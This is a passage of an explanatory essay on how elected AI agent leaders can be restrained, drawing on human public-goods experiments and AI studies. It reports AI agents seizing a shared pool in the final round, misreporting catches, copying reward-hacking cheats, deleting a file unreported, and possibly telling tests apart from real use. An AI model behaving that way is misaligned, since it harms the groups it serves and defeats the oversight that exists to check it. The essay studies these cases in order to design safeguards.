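| High, hidden | 83% | 77% | 8.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 |
| High, visible | 79% | 45% | 4.0 | 12.3 | 16.9 |

Overall, 83% of punishers abused their power at least once. Some may have been trying to raise everyone's contributions gradually, including their own, in which case their early fines would still count as abuse. But the results were the same when Hoeft and Mill compared each fine with the punisher's contribution in the following round.

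More power made abuse grow faster. When contributions were hidden, the amount of abuse rose by about 0.17 tokens a round with high power and 0.07 with low power, a total increase of roughly 5 and 2 tokens over the whole game. The average frequency of abuse did not differ significantly between high and low power, so the evidence that more power made punishers worse comes from the faster growth in the amount of abuse.

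Making contributions visible roughly halved abuse when punishers had high power. When they had low power, it made no significant difference on average, and abuse may have grown slightly faster. Hoeft and Mill had expected openness to work less well on the most powerful punishers. They suggest that people with overwhelming power may see it as a responsibility when others are watching, while those with less power worry about their own position. They did not test this explanation.

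Openness probably worked here through something like shame or a wish to look fair, since it could not have worked through fear of removal. An AI leader may have no equivalent motive, in which case a visible record would restrain it only if somebody could act on what the record showed.

Members still did fairly well under these punishers, even though the punishers contributed less than their fair share. At the average contributions across all groups, the punisher earned about 40 tokens a round and each of the others about 33 before fines, compared with 20 each if nobody had contributed.

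Winning a vote doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of self-dealing. Hoeft and Mill report that the democratically chosen punishers in Castillo and Hamman (2020) also contributed too little. Punishers had to pay to punish in that experiment, so some may have contributed less to recover the expense.

### Leaders who take bribes

A leader may also be captured, serving whoever bribes it instead of the whole group. If one of the four firms' agents misses its week of upkeep, it could offer the leader some of its computing time in return for a clean record. Both would gain, and the agents that did their work would lose out.

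*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes a bribery experiment that Muthukrishna and three colleagues published in 2017. In Canada, 274 people played public goods games in groups of four to seven. Each member had 10 points a round, and the program picked a new leader at random every round.

In the ordinary version, members divided their points between themselves and the pot, and the leader could use a fixed tax to punish them. In the bribery version, members could also give points to the leader, who then chose whether to punish each member, accept that member's payment or do nothing. The instructions never called the payment a bribe.

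The experiment also varied how many points each member received for every point in the pot (0.3 or 0.6) and how many points the leader could remove for each tax point spent (one or three).

A bribe can tempt both a member and the leader when the return on contributions to the pot is low. Suppose a group has five people, and each contributed point pays everyone 0.3 points. If a member contributes all 10 of their points, each person receives 3. If the member instead keeps 6 and gives the leader 4, both end up with more than 3, while the other three members lose 3 points each. Any bribe between 3 and 7 points would benefit both the member and the leader.

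When each contributed point gives everyone 0.6 points, a member's full contribution of 10 points gives everyone 6, and the member and the leader can't both get more than that by splitting the 10 points between them. Bribery reduced contributions in those groups too, perhaps because leaders could punish members who didn't bribe them.

On average, contributions were 25% lower when bribery was possible, or about 1.4 points less per person each round. The odds of accepting a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders as for weak ones, but strong leaders were no more likely to punish. When the pot paid little, giving leaders more power raised contributions if bribery was impossible but lowered them if it was possible.

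#### When openness backfired

Muthukrishna and colleagues tested two kinds of openness. Partial openness revealed only how much the leader had put in the pot. Full openness also revealed every member's contribution and bribe, without names, and how the leader had responded.

The next table shows the changes in contributions in standard deviations, a measure of how much contributions typically varied. The average loss of 1.4 points equaled 0.43 standard deviations.

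| Leader's power and return from the pot | Effect of allowing bribery | Effect of adding partial openness | Effect of adding full openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak leader, low return | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Strong leader, low return | −0.53 | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.47 |
| Weak leader, high return | −0.39 | +0.09 (weakly significant) | +0.24 |
| Strong leader, high return | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

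When the pot paid little, full openness undid most of the damage if leaders were strong but had no effect if they were weak. In the weak-leader case, partial openness made matters slightly worse, by roughly a third of a point. Members learned that leaders contributed little, and the leaders lacked the power to make anyone contribute more. Muthukrishna argues that under those conditions, people only learn from openness how large a bribe to pay.

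Openness helped most when leaders were powerful, as it did in Bonn. Members couldn't vote a leader out in either experiment, so neither measured how well openness works when it informs an election.

In a public goods experiment by Khadjavi and colleagues (2017), which Hoeft and Mill describe, officials embezzled more when everyone could see what all the groups had done. But the officials also learned more about the members then, and may have been taking money to punish those who contributed little.

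### When voters see the decision but not the result

Some decisions take a long time to prove right or wrong. Suppose the leader of the four firms' agents knows from the server's logs that a disk is likely to fail. Replacing it would use up everyone's budget this week, and the other agents believe the disk is fine. If the leader replaces it, they will see the expense but not the failure it prevented, so a leader that wants to be re-elected may leave the disk alone. Political scientists call it pandering when a leader does what voters think is right instead of what it knows is right.

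*An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (Woon, 2014) tested whether re-election restrains officials, using 110 people, mostly students. In each of 30 rounds, the program paired a voter with an official, who chose policy A or B. A was the right choice for the voter 60% of the time, and B 40%. The official knew which was right, but the voter saw only which policy the official had chosen. The voter then either re-elected the official or picked an unknown challenger.

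Officials and challengers each had an 80% chance of sharing the voter's interests. Those who did earned a reward for choosing the right policy, and the others earned it for choosing the wrong one. For both kinds, re-election was worth either three or seven times as much as the policy reward.

If all officials followed their own policy interests, about 86% of those who chose A would share voters' interests, compared with 73% of those who chose B and 80% of challengers. Rational voters would therefore re-elect officials who chose A and replace those who chose B. Officials who foresaw this would always choose A, even when they knew B was right, and voters would get the right policy only 60% of the time.

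Voters re-elected 87% of officials who chose A, the popular policy, and 55% of those who chose B. When re-election was worth 175 points and choosing their preferred policy was worth 25, officials who preferred B earned about 150 points on average if they pandered by choosing A, compared with about 123 if they chose B.

Most officials passed up this gain. When those who shared the voter's interests knew B was right, they pandered by choosing A only 19% of the time, and 59% of participants never pandered. With the larger re-election reward, however, the rate of pandering rose from 11% in the early rounds to 25% in the late ones. The few people who could explain the logic of re-election pandered in 48% of their opportunities.

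An AI leader that reasons carefully about its incentives might behave more like those few than like the typical participant, although Woon's experiment can't show this. It would then be most likely to pander when the office is valuable, which is also when the threat of removal best deters ordinary cheating.

Voters would have earned 160 points a round with officials who never faced re-election, slightly more than the 155 with officials who did. They would have earned only 120 by deciding for themselves, because they didn't know which policy was right. When Woon let people choose among the three systems, 39% chose officials who never faced re-election and 30% chose each of the others.

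That ranking depends on how many leaders are trustworthy. An official who never faces re-election and follows its own interests chooses correctly 80% of the time here, compared with 60% for voters who decide for themselves. If fewer than 60% of officials shared the voters' interests, voters would do better to choose the policy themselves, as supporters of voting on rules recommend.

### A leader that writes its own report

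AI agents may know even less than Woon's voters, who at least saw the decision. A leader that writes the only report on a group's state can hide both its decisions and their results. In AgentElect, only the leader saw the true catches before reporting them. In Borah's simulation, kings who could misreport the size of the pool usually did.

One independent measurement can make such lies much harder. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Four take 10 tons each, while the leader takes 20 and reports 10. If a sensor shows that 40 tons remain, the four can add up their own catches and work out that the leader took 20. This works only if they tell each other honestly what they caught. If one of them also lied, the others would know only that somebody had taken more than they reported.

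The members in Bonn who saw only total contributions could have made the same calculation if the experiment had let them talk. Three of them could have subtracted their combined contributions from the total to find the punisher's.

The group can also check a leader by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. This is becoming less dependable because several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

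### Practical limits on a leader

The experiments support some safeguards directly, while others are only reasonable inferences from them.

| Safeguard | Evidence from people | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on what the leader may take from the pool | Tested: groups left more with a boss than with a king | Tested: pools lasted longer with a boss than with a king |
| A cap on fines | Tested: abuse grew more slowly when contributions were hidden | Inferred |
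| Records the leader cannot alter | Partly tested: visible contributions helped in some groups only | Partly tested: kings who could misreport took a larger share |
| No payments to the leader | Tested: contributions were higher without bribery | Inferred |
| Short terms | Inferred | Inferred |
| A separate monitor | Inferred | Inferred |

A cap on fines need not weaken enforcement much. In the Bonn experiment, members contributed about as much when the punisher had 30 tokens as when it had 120. To deter free-riding, the cap per member must exceed what an agent gains by contributing nothing, which is *e*(1 − *m*/*N*) for an agent with *e* tokens in a group of *N* whose pot is multiplied by *m*. With 20 tokens each and a doubled pot, the cap must exceed 10 tokens in a group of four and 16 in a group of ten.

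The software should keep the records, because a leader that can edit them can protect whoever bribes it. In the database example, the server could log each agent's upkeep automatically and show the log to everyone. Blocking bribes is harder. The software can refuse a transfer of tokens, but an agent could still offer the leader a favour, such as taking its next shift.

Short terms limit how long a bad leader can do damage. They also shorten the final term, when the leader faces no later election. In a 20-round game, that final term lasts five rounds if elections are held every five rounds, but only one if they are held every round. Keeping the end date secret would also help, because the leader could not be sure it had faced its last vote. GPT-4o's kings, which knew when the game would end, waited until the last round to seize the pool.

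Frequent elections give voters less time to see how a decision turned out, which encourages leaders to pander. A group could vote often on whether the leader has followed the rules, which it can check immediately, and judge decisions such as whether to replace a disk only after the results are known.

A separate monitor would raise the chance that voters discover cheating. Suppose an allocator like those in the experiment by Hamman and colleagues could gain 85 tokens by cheating, and another term was worth 200 tokens. If discovery lowered its chance of re-election by 63 percentage points, the monitor would have to catch cheating at least 67% of the time to make cheating unprofitable. The monitor should run on a different model from the leader where possible, since a copy of the leader might miss the same things. The leader should also have no power to fine, reward or replace the monitor.

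## How far do results from human groups apply to AI agents?

Most of the evidence on how to restrain a leader comes from experiments with people. Some of those results should hold for any kind of player because they follow from the payoffs. In the Canadian bribery experiment, some bribes would benefit both the member and the leader, whether the players were students or programs. In the nine-member game by Hamman, Weber and Woon, any five members could gain by making the other four pay.

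Other results depend on human motives that AI agents may not share, such as shame, gratitude or a reluctance to break promises. In SanctSim, for example, every model gave more rewards than punishments, while people had done the opposite.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 45 models could predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets, including economic games and moral dilemmas. A score of 100 means the prediction was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than assuming people choose every option equally often. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

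Suppose 80% of people choose the first of two options. A model with a score of 40.8 might predict 62%, which is closer to 50% than to 80%. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions when most people agreed but made them worse when people disagreed.

These models are old by late 2026, and larger models scored higher, so current ones may do better. SimBench also consists of single questions about what people do, so it doesn't measure how a model behaves when it plays for itself over many rounds. It does show that simulations with language models are a poor substitute for experiments with people, and experiments with people are probably a poor substitute for experiments with language models.

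Groups of agents may also be more alike than groups of people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that levels of cooperation varied less in simulated groups than in human ones. If the members of a group are also more alike, an election offers less choice.

### Voters who are copies of each other

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why a group can judge better than its members. Suppose nine voters choose between two candidates, and each independently picks the better one 70% of the time. The majority is then right about 90% of the time. If all nine always vote alike, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single voter.

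Agents that run on the same model and read the same speeches are close to the second case. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of repeated attempts at mathematics problems, *N* correlated votes are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, where *ρ* is the average correlation between the voters' errors.

| Correlation between errors | Nine voters are worth | A hundred voters are worth |
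|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.3, nine voters are equivalent to slightly fewer than three independent ones, who would be right about 78% of the time. Adding more voters of the same kind barely helps.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

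*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the others often outvoted it. Judging a candidate is a different task from answering an exam question, so the models' errors could be more or less correlated in an election.

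Correlated votes usually make elections worse, but they limit the damage when a candidate fools most of the voters. If each of nine independent voters picks the better candidate only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. Nine copies of one such voter that always agree would be right 40% of the time.

Copies should also find it easier to remove a bad leader, because copies with the same information would probably agree on a replacement. A cheating leader can survive when three critics each vote for themselves.

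But a candidate could exploit the similarity. If it has access to the model the voters run on, it can test speeches on copies of them until one works. A human politician can test a speech on a focus group, but not on copies of the voters.

### Agents that follow each other

Voters can also become alike by watching each other. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it what all the others currently preferred, and asked it to choose again. Each agent had about ten turns. Nobody told the agents to agree or rewarded them for it.

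Groups of 50 agents became unanimous in all 20 runs when the agents ran on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, but never when they ran on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose the first option was about ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)], where *m* is the first option's lead as a share of the group and *β* is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. If 60 of 100 agents prefer the first option, *m* is 0.2. With a *β* of 1, the next agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the existing split. With a *β* of 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo's results, the agent chooses it about 82% of the time, so a small lead grows quickly.

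Agents' tendency to follow the majority usually weakened as groups grew. Groups were unlikely to agree in a reasonable time beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tendency was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

The agents in the 2026 *Science Advances* study had no correct answer to find and nothing at stake, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. Agents with a good reason to prefer one candidate might resist the majority. But if agents vote one at a time in public, a few early votes could decide the result. The agents in the AI Village voted in a shared chat, which carries this risk. A secret ballot with simultaneous votes would avoid it, as it does for people.

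Adding people to the electorate may not provide an independent check if they talk to the agents first. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people adjusted more than agents did as mixed groups reached a consensus.

Agents also copy bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, and most agents that saw a cheat marked as rejected also copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

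This weakens one of the benefits of elections. Agents may still copy a cheating leader after voting it out, and they could learn how to cheat from an open record that shows exactly what it did. A safer record would show who broke which rule and how that harmed the group, and only an auditor would see the method.

### Agents that play a part

Unlike people, who bring their own character to an experiment, AI agents get much of theirs from their instructions. The selfish candidates in AgentElect were selfish because Faulkner and colleagues told them to be. These candidates may have been acting out a familiar role, which voters may have recognised.

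Small changes to such instructions can greatly change how agents behave. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The agents received the same personality in different formats, such as a plain statement, a fuller description or a table. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain statement and 23.0% with the fuller description.

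The next table shows the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of rewording produced.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the personality | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Format of the record of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

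When GPT-5.2 played against simple programs with fixed strategies, switching from the plain version to the fuller description changed its cooperation by only 27 points on average. Two agents that react to each other can turn a small difference into a large one, although for DeepSeek the effect shrank.

The way a game is presented also affects whether models cooperate. Larger models cooperated almost all the time when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not when they were called "Circle" and "Square", according to *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026). In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models that saw only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas made the selfish choice about 91% of the time. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories also made models more selfish. A group that cooperates in a story about fishing might therefore cooperate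 less when its task is presented as a table of payoffs.

People also respond to how a situation is described. In the experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, people who played kings took far more from a common pool than from other people's contributions, although the possible payoffs were the same. But most people are unlikely to stop cooperating because of a change of format they would hardly notice.

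Selfishness that comes from a prompt is still realistic. A firm might prompt its agent to keep the firm's costs down, and the agent will act on that. This is a problem for elections because the firm can change the prompt the day after its agent wins, and the record that voters relied on may then no longer predict how the agent will behave.

The four firms could prevent this by fixing the leader's instructions for its whole term and letting every voter read them. Voters would then know more about their leader's orders than citizens usually know about a politician's private commitments.

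### Differences between models

Elections are most useful when candidates differ, and AI models differ a lot. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points a round against its cooperative ones, which earned 1.55. Claude's cooperative strategies were harder to exploit, and its two kinds of strategy earned almost the same against each other, 1.42 and 1.41. With either model, two cooperative strategies playing each other earned about 3 points each.

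That difference depended on the prompt. When the models first had to criticise and revise their strategies, the aggressive strategies' advantage was only 0.04 points for GPT-4o and 0.08 for Claude. A model's reputation for being easy or hard to exploit may therefore apply only when it is given particular instructions.

Current models also differ widely in honesty. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and didn't report it. The next table gives the results for six of the 20 models, including three figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

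| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Suppose the four firms' agents run on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7. A leader chosen at random would cheat in about 16% of such tasks on average. If voters only rejected the worst candidate and then chose at random from the other three, the rate would fall to about 4%.

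These figures are a better argument for choosing leaders carefully than for electing them, because a person appointing the leader could read the same table. They also depend on the test. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on the task designed to tempt agents into cheating, far more than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

### Do newer models still need a leader?

The agents in AgentElect ran on models that companies have since replaced. If current models cooperated without a leader, adding one would bring risks and few benefits.

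*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in two games for five agents. In the first, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a shared river. In the second, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The agents couldn't talk, had no leader and had to work out some of the rules. Each group played the same map five times and kept notes between attempts.

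No group solved either problem. In the river game, most groups came to rely on fewer cleaners, as agents noticed that others would do the work. In the orchard game, every group ate the last apple before time ran out. Groups of Opus 5.5 agents lasted much longer than the others because they waited for apples to grow back, but from the third attempt on, most of them concluded that waiting wasn't worthwhile.

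Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one group. In the river game, Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The group did well, but Opus earned far less than it had in a group with copies of itself. In the orchard, Opus stopped restraining itself, and wrote in one of its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

Some of the best current models therefore still free-ride, at least when they can't communicate. A leader with the power to limit everyone's harvest might help in cases like the orchard, where one restrained agent could not protect the apples from four others. But each comparison used only three maps, and nobody has yet run these games with an elected leader.

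The mixed groups also make it harder for voters to predict how a candidate will behave. In its first attempts among its own copies, Opus 5.5 waited for apples to grow back, but in the mixed group it soon stopped waiting. Voters who knew only those first attempts would have expected more restraint than it showed. Akkil and colleagues also found that models behaved differently in the mixed town than in towns of their own kind. Voters should therefore give most weight to how a candidate has behaved in the group it would lead. Human behavior also depends on the group, since many people cooperate only as much as others do.

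### What people can do with an AI leader

Operators can copy an AI candidate and test it before it takes office. Suppose a candidate has a 1% chance of ruining a shared resource during its term. One trial term would probably not reveal the fault, but 300 trials in copies of the group would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Each trial has to cover the whole term, because some leaders misbehave only at the end. The GPT-4o kings in Borah's simulation behaved well until the last round. The candidate must also not recognise the trials as tests.

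Copying also makes track records more informative. If thousands of copies of a model are working elsewhere, their conduct is evidence about how another copy would behave as leader, even if that copy has never led this group. But if voters replace a leader with another copy that has the same instructions, the new leader may behave the same way.

Operators can also restart a leader from an earlier saved state. This could help if something in the leader's memory, such as a long quarrel with another agent, has made it worse. It wouldn't help if the leader's powers are the cause, since the restarted leader would have the same powers. Restarting would also erase any promises the leader had made since the state was saved, unless the group kept a record of them. Whoever can restart the leader has more authority than the leader does, even if the agents elected it.

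Voters can inspect an AI leader's plans more thoroughly than a politician's promises. Willis and colleagues turned each strategy into a short computer program, which people could read and test before using it. Candidates could submit programs that set catch limits and fines, and the group could run the winner's program exactly as written. The winner then couldn't break its promises or respond to anything its program didn't cover, so the election would be close to a vote on rules.

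The threat of losing office may also affect AI agents differently. People may want to stay in power for the status or the pay, but an AI agent may not care about the office itself, in which case the threat won't deter it. An agent instructed to maximise its firm's profit, however, may value the office as a way to benefit the firm, and voters would have good reason to worry about such a leader.

AI agents act quickly, which makes bad leaders more dangerous but elections easier to hold. Suppose a leader makes two decisions a second, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing permanent damage. If the group votes once a minute, the leader makes 120 decisions between votes, with an 11% chance that at least one does permanent damage. Agents can vote within seconds, so they could hold elections after a fixed number of decisions instead of a fixed time. Even then, a single decision can do permanent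 damage, so the software would have to hold back any irreversible action, such as deleting the firms' records, until the other agents or a person had approved it.
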